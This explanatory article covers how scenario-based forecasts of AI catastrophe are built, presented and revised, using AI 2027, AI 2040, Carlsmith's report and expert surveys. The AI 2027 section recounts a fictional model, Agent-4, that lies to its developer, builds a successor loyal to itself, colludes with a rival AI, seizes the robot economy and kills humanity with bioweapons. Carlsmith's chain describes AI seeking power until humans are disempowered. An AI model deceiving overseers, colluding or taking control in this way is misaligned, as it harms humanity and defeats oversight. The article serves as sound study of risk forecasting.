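# Scenario-based forecasts of AI catastrophe: how to present them and how to revise them

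## What a scenario-based forecast of AI catastrophe is

A scenario-based forecast of AI catastrophe is an estimate of how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to do enormous harm, or how soon it will. The estimate is based on a scenario that describes what happens first, what follows, who reacts and how it ends. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known example, describes a company that automates its own research. In one of the two endings, the resulting AI kills all humans in 2030. The public usually knows such a forecast by its headline figure, which is a single probability, date or death toll. That figure depends on assumptions about technology and about what people will do, and it should be revised when those assumptions change.

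These forecasts concern transformative AI, meaning AI that would change economic and social life at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Forecasters set different thresholds for "catastrophe", so a probability of catastrophe means little unless the forecaster states the threshold. Some count only human extinction, some count any permanent loss of human control over the future, and some count any event that kills at least a certain number of people.

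### Forecast, scenario and projection

A forecast states what will happen, with a probability that accounts for everything the forecaster is unsure about, as when a weather service puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70%. A projection states what would happen if certain assumptions held, as when an engineer tells a town council, "if the dam fails, the town floods." The scenario is the story of the failure itself, such as a wet spring, a full reservoir, a crack that nobody repairs and a breach at night. It can be useful to the council even without a probability.

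Different evidence counts against each kind of statement. One dry day after a 70% forecast of rain is weak evidence against the weather service, and a long run of such days is strong evidence. If the dam holds and the town stays dry, the engineer was not wrong, because the claim was about what would happen if the dam failed. Epidemiologists publish conditional projections like the engineer's during outbreaks.

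Conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another has happened, connects the engineer's projection to a forecast. Suppose she thinks the dam has a 1% chance of failing this year, and that the town would have a 90% chance of flooding if it did. The probability of a failure followed by a flood is then 0.9%. A newspaper that reports the 90% without saying that it assumes a failure overstates the danger from a dam failure a hundredfold. To forecast the total chance of flooding, the engineer would also have to add the probability that the town floods while the dam is intact.

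People write AI scenarios for different purposes, though the prose can look much the same. Some writers try to predict what will happen, and describe the course of events they find most plausible. Others explore several futures without saying which is most likely, as governments do and as the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, did with the help of outside experts. Others recommend a course of action and show where it would lead.

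### The origin of the form

Daniel Kokotajlo did much to shape today's predictive AI scenarios. For a 2021 workshop, he asked participants to write plausible future histories and then criticize the weak points in each other's. One sample objection in *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?"

His own contribution was *What 2026 looks like* (2021). He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on to 2026. He argued that most authors work backwards from a chosen ending, whereas reality runs forwards. He meant to continue to extinction, utopia or something equally final, but published only the years to 2026. He expected the world to diverge quickly from his account, and challenged critics to find an equally detailed one from the same year that had done better.

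The post earned Kokotajlo a reputation. The AI Futures Project, which he later founded, credits it with anticipating chain-of-thought reasoning (models working through a problem in written steps), sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write AI 2027, listed some misses in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025): the export controls came in 2022, not 2024; AI matched human players at the board game Diplomacy three years early; and the predicted wave of AI propaganda did not arrive. Kokotajlo also predicted that enthusiasm for AI would fade in 2024, but investment kept growing. The AI Futures Project and Alexander, a collaborator of Kokotajlo's, are friendly judges, and nobody set a scoring rule beforehand. Still, the post was specific enough for people to argue over which parts came true, unlike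 most writing about the future.

### AI 2027

The sequel appeared on April 3, 2025. Kokotajlo had by then left OpenAI. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student specialising in computing hardware; and Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them readable. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out events in assigned roles, and on comments from more than a hundred people. They used the 2021 method but put more work into it, writing one period after another until they reached an ending, then discarding the draft and starting again.

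The chapters set in 2025 and 2026 each cover several months, and those set in 2027 each cover one. The story centers on OpenBrain, a fictional American company with a Chinese rival called DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In early 2026 it makes algorithmic progress 50% faster with its AI systems than it would without them. China steals the company's best model in February 2027. A month later OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and after that each generation of AI helps to build the next.

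| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
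| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

By September 2027 OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning it has goals OpenBrain did not intend, and it is working against the company. Researchers find suggestive but inconclusive signs of this, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using the model, and the story branches at that decision.

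In the "race" ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. An AI called Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, which wins the government's trust and then control of a fast-growing robot economy. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, strike a bargain with each other that looks like a peace settlement. In mid-2030 the merged AI releases biological weapons.

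In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Outside researchers establish that Agent-4 has been lying, shut it down and replace it with weaker models that reason in English that humans can read. The President forces the trailing American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, and the researchers eventually build a superintelligence that does what its overseers want. The overseers are a small committee of executives and officials, who now hold power over the fate of humanity and happen to use it fairly well. A forecaster who counts the permanent concentration of power as a catastrophe, and not only extinction, might not call this a good outcome.

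Switching two votes changes the ending of *AI 2027* from extinction to survival, but the two endings are not meant to be equally likely. The *AI 2027* team first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them, and then asked what would most likely have to happen for humans to stay in control. In a 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team had also feared that publishing a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group long pessimistic about AI risk, accepted only the race ending as realistic and described the other as an exercise in hope.

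The story has five research supplements, on computing power, timelines (when the superhuman coder arrives), takeoff (how fast capabilities grow after that), AI goals and security. For takeoff, the authors estimated how long each step between milestones would take with humans alone improving the software, then shortened the estimate to allow for the AI's help. The resulting distributions are conditional on a superhuman coder arriving in March 2027. For computing power and AI goals, the authors roughly did the modeling first and wrote the plot from the results. According to Lifland, the timelines and takeoff work came late, when moving the plot by a year would have meant a great deal of rewriting, and it served mainly to explain the authors' reasoning.

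AI 2027 presents its scenario as a "best guess" and gives predictive accuracy as the goal. It also calls the scenario one of many possible futures. The year in the title was its authors' single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. Lifland described the aim as the most plausible story they could write at that level of detail. On the large questions, such as whether the AI ends up misaligned and whether the government gets involved, they wrote what they thought most likely. The details were less certain. For example, they had to give Agent-4 particular goals, and Lifland recalled giving that choice a probability of perhaps 10 or 20%.

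Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have produced the most likely story. Lifland gives the example of a shock with a 3% chance of occurring in any month. The best guess for each month is that there will be no shock, yet the chance of at least one over thirty months is about 60%. A plausible history therefore has to contain some individually improbable events, and whoever picks them will almost certainly pick the wrong ones. This makes the broad course of AI 2027 a better basis for judging it than details such as a committee's 6–4 vote.

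### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second large scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. Unlike AI 2027, it is presented as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Four of its six named authors had also worked on AI 2027, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

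Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explained how the plan works in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace an estimated 98.5% of the existing ones, and move them into data centres that both sides can inspect. They then raise a shared limit on AI capability, pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most gifted humans, and use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend. The group calculates that anyone who had secretly kept the other 1.5% of chips would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, so the plan has to finish before then.

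Plan A assumes that the United States makes only good choices. Everyone else, including China, has to behave believably and may try to thwart the plan when that benefits them. Plan A is thus a large-scale projection, a claim about what would follow if one government acted wisely. It claims that this course is plausible enough to aim for, but not that the government will take it. A reader commenting under the announcement doubted that it was plausible, and thought Washington would sooner take over the AI companies than leave them in private hands while it negotiated with Beijing. That reader was disputing the assumption about the United States, but a critic could accept the assumption and still dispute the 98.5%.

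### Why write scenarios, and what goes wrong

An author could state a probability and a date without telling a story. The best argument for including the story is that the author must then make separate claims fit together. For example, someone can believe in the abstract that a slowdown would give researchers time to make AI safe, and also that the race with China is close. Lifland and his colleagues tried for a while to write a version of the slowdown ending in which the researchers had much more than a few months, but could not find geopolitical assumptions for it that seemed realistic. A list of probabilities might never have shown that the two beliefs were hard to reconcile.

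Readers can also check a detailed story's predictions against events. AI 2027 forecast in its footnotes that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. Anyone could look up the results a few months later. Such checks mostly test the early, better-grounded part of the story, so good scores in 2025 would be weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave in 2030.

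Another reason, according to Lifland, is that people read stories to the end and find them more urgent than abstract arguments. This appeal also creates a problem, because a vivid story spreads more widely than its qualifications.

A scenario's date can be repeated without the conditions it depends on, because a headline usually has room only for the date. AI 2027 forecasts superintelligence by December 2027 if a superhuman coder arrives that March, and the 2030 date in Plan A assumes that governments fail to act.

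The public can mistake a scenario for a flat prediction. In July 2025 a columnist at Cityview (2025), a Des Moines magazine, told readers that AI would soon outthink us and "then kill us, the report predicts", and quoted the passage on biological weapons. He presented one branch of a branching story as the forecast, though the mistake was not wholly his fault, because the report had said it aimed for predictive accuracy. A year later Axios' *First look* (2026) presented Plan A as a call to slow down, which is how Plan A had described itself. A plain label may help, but two news items are thin evidence.

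The public can mistake a revision, which updates an estimate because of new evidence or a better model, for a retraction, which withdraws a claim that the forecasters conclude they should not have made at all. In July 2025 the AI Futures Project reported in a note added to AI 2027 that model updates had moved its median date for the superhuman coder a year and a half later, though 2027 remained a serious possibility. Readers who remembered only the year in the title could easily take this revision as an admission that the whole forecast had been wrong.

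## How assumptions become a headline probability

People who work on AI often sum up their fears in one number, the probability of catastrophe, which they call p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists Elon Musk's number as about 20%, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's as 10–25%, and AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's as 99.99%. These people do not all mean the same thing by catastrophe, and each number also depends on beliefs about how fast AI will improve and how people will respond. Working through an estimate is the simplest way to see how those beliefs produce the number.

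### Adding up the scenarios

Just as the dam engineer had to count floods with and without a dam failure, a forecaster of AI catastrophe has to add up the danger over every way the future might go. Write S₁, S₂ and so on for the scenarios, and C for catastrophe. P(S₁) is the probability of the first scenario, and P(C | S₁) is the probability of catastrophe if that scenario comes about. The total is then

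P(C) = P(S₁) × P(C | S₁) + P(S₂) × P(C | S₂) + … + P(Sₙ) × P(C | Sₙ)

or, for short, P(C) = Σ P(Sᵢ) × P(C | Sᵢ). Mathematicians call this the law of total probability. It works only if the scenarios exclude one another and together cover every case.

Here is an invented forecaster's view:

| Scenario | Probability of the scenario | Probability of catastrophe in it | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
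| Fast AI progress without strong safeguards | 30% | 20% | 6.0% |
| Fast AI progress with strong safeguards | 20% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Slow AI progress | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 7.5% |

This forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% if progress is fast and there are no safeguards, 14% if progress is fast, with or without safeguards, and 7.5% overall. The 14% comes from dividing the 7 percentage points of overall risk that involve fast progress by the 50% chance of fast progress. All three numbers reflect the same view, but if reporters asked her different questions and each published a different number, readers could think she had changed her mind.

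Four-fifths of her total comes from a scenario that she thinks probably won't happen. She might sensibly write her most detailed story about that scenario, since most of the danger lies there. Readers would be wrong to take that story as her prediction.

Adding up the scenarios counts some catastrophes twice if the scenarios overlap. This would happen if she added a fourth row for a war over Taiwan, because a war could break out under fast or slow progress. The total would be too low if the list left out a possibility, so "slow progress" in her table has to include a world in which AI stops improving altogether.

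Three scenarios are few enough to assess by hand, but the number grows quickly as uncertainties are combined. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning, gives an example in which three possible dates for human-level AI and three levels of difficulty in making it safe already produce nine combinations. Kilian and colleagues, whose work the group reviews, listed 14 uncertain features of the future with 47 possible values between them, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. They surveyed experts and used a computer method to find four scenarios that matched clusters in the answers. Scenarios like these may help a planner, but a forecaster would have to add a fifth for everything else to use them in the formula.

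Judging each feature of a scenario separately doesn't work either, because the features interact. Convergence Analysis points out, for example, that an early arrival of human-level AI might be better than a later one if AI turns out to be easy to control, even though a later arrival sounds safer.

### Multiplying the steps of one scenario

A forecaster can also split a single route to catastrophe into steps. She estimates the probability of the first step, then the probability of each later step given that all the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies these probabilities. For three steps, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

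The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk. He asked how likely it was that AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. By this he meant, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilization. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans and understand what gaining power would do for them.

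The table gives his six premises and the probability he assigns to each, assuming the premises above it are true. The last two columns, calculated from his figures, show the final product if the probability of one premise alone changes by ten percentage points.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product if 10 points lower | Product if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
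| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| Their power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |

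Carlsmith's own figures multiply to 5.1%, which he reported as about 5%. He thought he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that did not quite fit the premises. He left out other catastrophes, such as people deliberately using AI to cause great harm.

Changing one premise by ten points never moves the product by much more than one percentage point, but changes in the same direction compound. Someone who rates each of the first five premises ten points higher than Carlsmith gets 12%, more than twice his figure, and someone who rates each ten points lower gets 1.8%. When Carlsmith put in his own low and high estimates, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

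In May 2022, thirteen months after making the report public, Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. The note doesn't give new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell whether he changed his mind a little about many of them or a lot about one. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value, for example from 40% to 46% or from 65% to 75%, is enough to double the original product. Both estimates predate ChatGPT and are now useful mostly as an example of the method.

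### The case against long chains

Some critics think that multiplying probabilities along a long chain of premises makes the final estimate too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, named this the multiple-stage fallacy. It happens partly because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. A forecaster who never goes above 90% for any premise will give at most a 35% chance to a conclusion with ten premises and at most 12% to one with twenty, so she could lower her estimate just by splitting the same argument into more premises.

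People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. If companies have built dangerous systems that look safe enough to sell, something has already gone badly wrong, and later failures should look more likely than they do today. Carlsmith tried to allow for this by raising his probability of trillion-dollar damage "a lot" on the assumption that the preceding premises had come true.

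A third difficulty is that catastrophe can happen even if a premise is false. For example, scientists might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive. Carlsmith accepted that the product of his probabilities was therefore a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI alone.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith framed the problem as avoiding a catastrophe, when he could have framed it as reaching a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely. This choice can greatly change the estimate. Suppose that reaching safety takes five achievements, and a forecaster gives each an 80% chance given the ones before it. The chance of safety is then only 33%. A forecaster who is reluctant to give high probabilities would therefore find catastrophe unlikely using Carlsmith's framing, but safety unlikely using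 the alternative.

Carlsmith replied, in the report and in the forum thread *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, that forecasters can also err by guessing a conclusion directly instead of dividing it into steps. They may overlook how many things the conclusion requires, and some conclusions do require many. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted this was a weak test, because he had grown used to the six-premise version and had tried to keep his answers consistent.

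The critics are right that a chain should not stand in for the probability of every AI catastrophe. It is more useful for finding out where people disagree. If one person says 5% and another says 50%, comparing their estimates for each step may show that they agree about the technology but differ over whether safe systems are much harder to build, which they could not learn from the totals alone.

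### Detailed stories and their outlines

Every detail that might turn out false makes a story less likely to come true as written. The probability that two things both happen can never be higher than the probability of either one. People often judge a more detailed story to be more likely, because a detail that fits makes the story easier to believe.

In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda as single, outspoken, bright and concerned with social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

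Professional forecasters made the same error. At a forecasting congress in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some of the 115 participants how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The estimate was more than three times higher when the scenario included a cause, though an invasion was only one of the ways relations could break down. Each participant saw only one version, so none of them could notice the contradiction.

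A reader of AI 2027 is in much the same position as the people who read about Poland. The story gives a cause for each event, so it can feel more plausible than the bare claim that AI might escape human control. If the outline of the story had a 20% chance of coming true (an invented figure), and Agent-4's particular goals had a 15% chance given that outline (the middle of Lifland's rough range), the two together would have a 3% chance. Including the dates, the theft of the model and the committee votes would lower the probability further.

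AI catastrophe can still be likely even if each detailed story about it is unlikely, because many different stories end in catastrophe. In the earlier dam story, the breach came at night after a wet spring, but the town would also flood if the dam failed at noon after a dry one. Two hundred mutually exclusive stories, each with a 0.1% chance, add up to a 20% chance that one of them happens. A critic who dismisses the danger because a committee is unlikely to vote 6–4 has argued against only one of a very large number of possible stories.

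Doubt about an assumption that all the stories share lowers the probability of every one of them. Every story in which AI takes power from humans needs an AI capable of doing so, and if such an AI is very unlikely this century, so are all the stories. Carlsmith had a vaguer doubt about the whole class. His picture struck him as "a very specific way things could go," and he suspected that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He tried to allow for this in his probabilities but admitted that it was difficult.

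### Harm, deadline and wording

Even a forecaster with settled beliefs will give different numbers to different questions. The largest regular survey of AI researchers on this subject, run by the research group AI Impacts, shows how much the answers depend on the question. AI Impacts published its latest round in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. According to the Hungarian news report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), the group emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues. It received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The group warns that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues.

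*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the main question from the 2023 round, which asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." In the latest round, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. A headline reporting a 10% chance of extinction would be wrong, because the question also covers outcomes in which humans survive but permanently lose power.

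Reporting the mean instead of the median nearly doubles the figure, because some researchers gave very high answers. A single figure also hides most of the disagreement among researchers. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more.

In 2023 the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A newspaper could truthfully report that researchers' estimate had doubled, using the median, or that it had risen by about two percentage points, using the mean. The change in the mean is probably the better guide, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a modest share of respondents change their minds.

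The wording of a question affects the answers too. In 2023 AI Impacts also asked how good or bad human-level machine intelligence would be for humans, and 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example. When the group asked directly about extinction or severe disempowerment, between 41.2% and 51.4% gave more than a 10% chance, depending on the version of the question, according to IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity*. These shares were higher even though "extremely bad" seems to cover more than extinction. Perhaps naming a particular disaster makes it seem more likely, as naming the invasion of Poland did, though the questions also differ in other ways.

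Wording has an even larger effect on dates. In the latest round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. Anyone who uses the survey to decide how likely "fast progress" is will therefore weight the scenarios very differently depending on which question they pick, even before considering catastrophe.

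The deadline should matter too. Convergence Analysis calculates that a risk of 1% a year adds up to about 63% over a century, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe for all hundred years is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The same belief could produce a headline of 1% or 63%, depending on the deadline. Carlsmith's estimate ran to 2070, while AI Impacts set no deadline in its main question. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 about the next hundred years instead, the typical answer was again 5%, according to IFLScience. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger would fall within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

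A forecast that counts lesser harms as catastrophes can produce a much higher probability. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies added no new protections. In that study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or a collapse of democratic norms. Those figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's because they are estimates of different events.

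Different experts answered these surveys, so the definition is unlikely to explain all the differences in their results. One small study held the definition fixed and still found a large disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 participants with opposing views of the danger discussed the question together. The concerned group, all experts in the field, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mostly people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, put it at 0.12%.

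### Catastrophe at a stated speed of progress

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It launched with AI experts, 60 "superforecasters" (people who had done unusually well in past forecasting tournaments), and about 1,400 members of the public. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Institute asked panelists how likely an AI catastrophe would be at different speeds of AI progress, which is P(C | Sᵢ) in the formula.

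Catastrophe here means a disaster related to AI that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI by 2030 matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

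| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Institute summarizes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the danger by leaving society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether early accidents would make governments act before a catastrophe could grow that large.

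The panel's estimates, all from one survey, also depended on how much harm an event had to cause to count. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 5% chance of a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity by the same year, even if AI progress was rapid.

To calculate a total from the table, a forecaster would need the probability of each scenario. The panel's estimates look like these probabilities, but the Institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of the world at the end of 2030. A commenter under *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, pointed out that the answer need not be a probability. Someone who is almost sure that 30% of panelists will choose "slow" should answer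 30%, and so should someone who thinks that share is only slightly more likely than not.

The scenarios may also not cover every case. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), a forum post about the panel's original scenarios, argues that even the slow one describes something close to human-level general intelligence by 2030. If so, the panel has no scenario in which AI stalls. The Institute itself describes AI as an assistant, which sounds more modest, and two panelists could easily read "slow" differently.

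Even with good weights, analysts should not multiply the experts' median estimates. Suppose three experts put the chance of rapid progress at 10%, 30% and 50%, and the chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid at 10%, 2% and 30%, respectively. Multiplying each expert's two estimates gives 1%, 0.6% and 15%, with a median of 1%. Multiplying the median chance of rapid progress (30%) by the median chance of catastrophe (10%) gives 3%, which matches none of the experts' products. The formula holds for one person's beliefs at a time, so an analyst should calculate each person's total before summarizing across people.

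The Institute also asked for the chance of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause, and calculated how much of that risk each respondent's answers attributed to AI. Among experts, the median share was 67% if progress was rapid and about 30% if it was slow.

### Separating the writers from the underwriters

So far the same person has usually written the scenario and judged how likely it is. This is a problem if detail makes stories persuasive, because the author has spent the most time with the details. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that some people write scenarios of AI catastrophe and that insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, estimate the probabilities and losses.

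Their approach is modeled on an exercise under the US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. The program sent insurers a scenario in which a car bomb spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the minute of the explosion and the wind direction. The program then asked the insurers to estimate their losses. No such attack has happened, so they could not look up the answer in their claims records.

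For AI, Carpenter and colleagues propose that an agency write a similarly specific story, such as one about a terrorist who uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Underwriters would estimate the probability of the event over a given period and the losses if it happened, and would track real incidents. The agency would combine their estimates into a revised figure for that kind of risk, publish it with the story, and then write another story. The agency could be an insurer, a nonprofit or part of the government.

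The simplest version of their mathematics comes from insurance. If N(t) is the number of catastrophes up to time t, and Z₁, Z₂ and so on are the losses from each, the total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

If a kind of disaster happens on average once a century and costs $500 billion (both figures are invented), the expected loss is $5 billion a year. An analyst who relied only on past events would estimate zero loss from a disaster that has never happened. Carpenter and colleagues therefore divide events into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has yet thought of. Each new story moves an event from the third group to the second, where underwriters can estimate the loss from it.

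They expect the process to restrain alarm as well as complacency, because an underwriter can give a low probability to a frightening but implausible story. They also want the stories to include the choices that could have prevented the disaster, which would help decision-makers even if the probabilities were poor. Their case for keeping writers and underwriters independent rests on a mathematical model that assumes nobody forgets a scenario once it is written down.

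The proposal addresses the problem of the persuasive author well, but underwriters would read the same vivid stories, and vivid details misled professional forecasters in 1982. Underwriters also need details such as the street corner and the wind direction to estimate losses, but each detail makes the exact event less probable. The probability of one bomb on one corner in Atlanta is close to zero, and the agency would want to know the probability of any such attack on any city. To estimate that, it would have to group the stories into broader classes and allow for those nobody had written. The Atlanta exercise gives little guidance here because its questions to insurers were mainly about what they would lose if the bomb went off, rather than how likely the attack was.

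## What the figure assumes people will do

In the Atlanta exercise, insurers assumed that the bomb had gone off, so they did not have to guess whether the police would find it first. A forecaster of AI catastrophe does have to consider whether people would intervene, because dangerous AI would probably take months or years to develop, and governments, companies and the public might see the danger and act. A forecast's response assumption is what it supposes they will do. Changing this assumption can move the headline figure more than changing any assumption about the technology.

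### Four response assumptions

Suppose the dam engineer finds a crack and tells the town council, which has not yet decided what to do. She could give four different probabilities that the dam will fail this year, all of them invented here:

| Response assumption | Question it answers | Engineer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | How dangerous is the crack if everyone ignores it? | 30% |
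| Present policy continues | Where does the current schedule of inspections and patching lead? | 10% |
| The response the forecaster expects | Will the dam fail? | 6.4% |
| A specified set of measures | What if the council lowers the water by five meters? | 1% |

She gets 6.4% by giving the council a 60% chance of keeping to its schedule and a 40% chance of lowering the water: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 1% = 6.4%. This is the law of total probability again, with responses in place of scenarios. Only the 6.4% is a forecast, because it alone includes her doubt about what the council will do. The other three figures are projections, and she could keep all three whatever the council decides.

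To forecast, she has to weigh every response she thinks possible. If she had assumed only the most likely one, she would have answered 10%, which is the present-policy projection.

Different people need different rows of the table. A family thinking of buying a house below the dam needs the 6.4%. The council needs the 10% and the 1%, because the difference between them is what it would gain by lowering the water. Everyone can see from the 30% how much depends on people acting. That figure is also the easiest to calculate, since the engineer has to understand only concrete and water, but it applies only if people watch a crack widen and do nothing.

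AI 2027 aims to depict the expected response, although a story can follow only one response at a time. AI 2040 specifies the measures it assumes. Many published figures come with no assumption about how people will respond, or with only the phrase "business as usual", which some people use to mean that nobody responds and others to mean that present policy continues.

### Report 9: half a million deaths if nobody acted

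Epidemiologists have argued publicly over assumptions about how people will respond, and they had actual deaths to compare with their projections. On March 16, 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) at Imperial College London released *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, usually called Report 9. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything about the virus.

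The team had adapted a simulation originally built for pandemic influenza. It placed simulated people in households, schools and workplaces to match census data, and let the virus pass between them. The team assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of those infected would die. With no control measures and no change in behavior, 81% of the population would catch the virus. Britain has about 65 million people, so multiplying these figures gives roughly 470,000 deaths, close to the simulation's result. The projection left out extra deaths from hospitals running out of beds.

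The same simulation gave very different totals for Great Britain under other responses:

| Response | Projected deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: for three months, isolate cases and quarantine their households, with people over 70 keeping their distance for four | about 250,000 |
| Suppression: isolation, quarantine and distancing by the whole population | 85,000–98,000 over two years |
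| Suppression with schools and universities closed as well | 8,700–39,000 over two years |

The suppression ranges depend on how many patients must reach intensive care before the government orders distancing. In the United States, mitigation would have left 1.1 to 1.2 million people dead.

In this simulation, the response affected the number of deaths far more than the virus's rate of spread did. When the team varied the number of people each case infects from 2.0 to 2.6, total deaths without a response ranged only from 410,000 to 550,000. At their central value of 2.4, the full set of measures cut deaths at least thirteenfold.

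Britain locked down a week after the report. By March 2022, official counts had passed 160,000 deaths in the United Kingdom and 950,000 in the United States. Critics said Imperial had overestimated the danger several times over and frightened governments into lockdowns. Its defenders answered that the estimate of 510,000 deaths was for an epidemic without a response, and that such an epidemic never happened. Ferguson and colleagues had themselves called the absence of any response "unlikely" and written that people would very probably change their behavior even without orders.

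The British death count alone isn't enough to show which side is right, because Britain had lockdowns and, from December 2020, vaccines. The count fell between the projections for suppression and mitigation, and Britain's actual response was also somewhere between those two policies.

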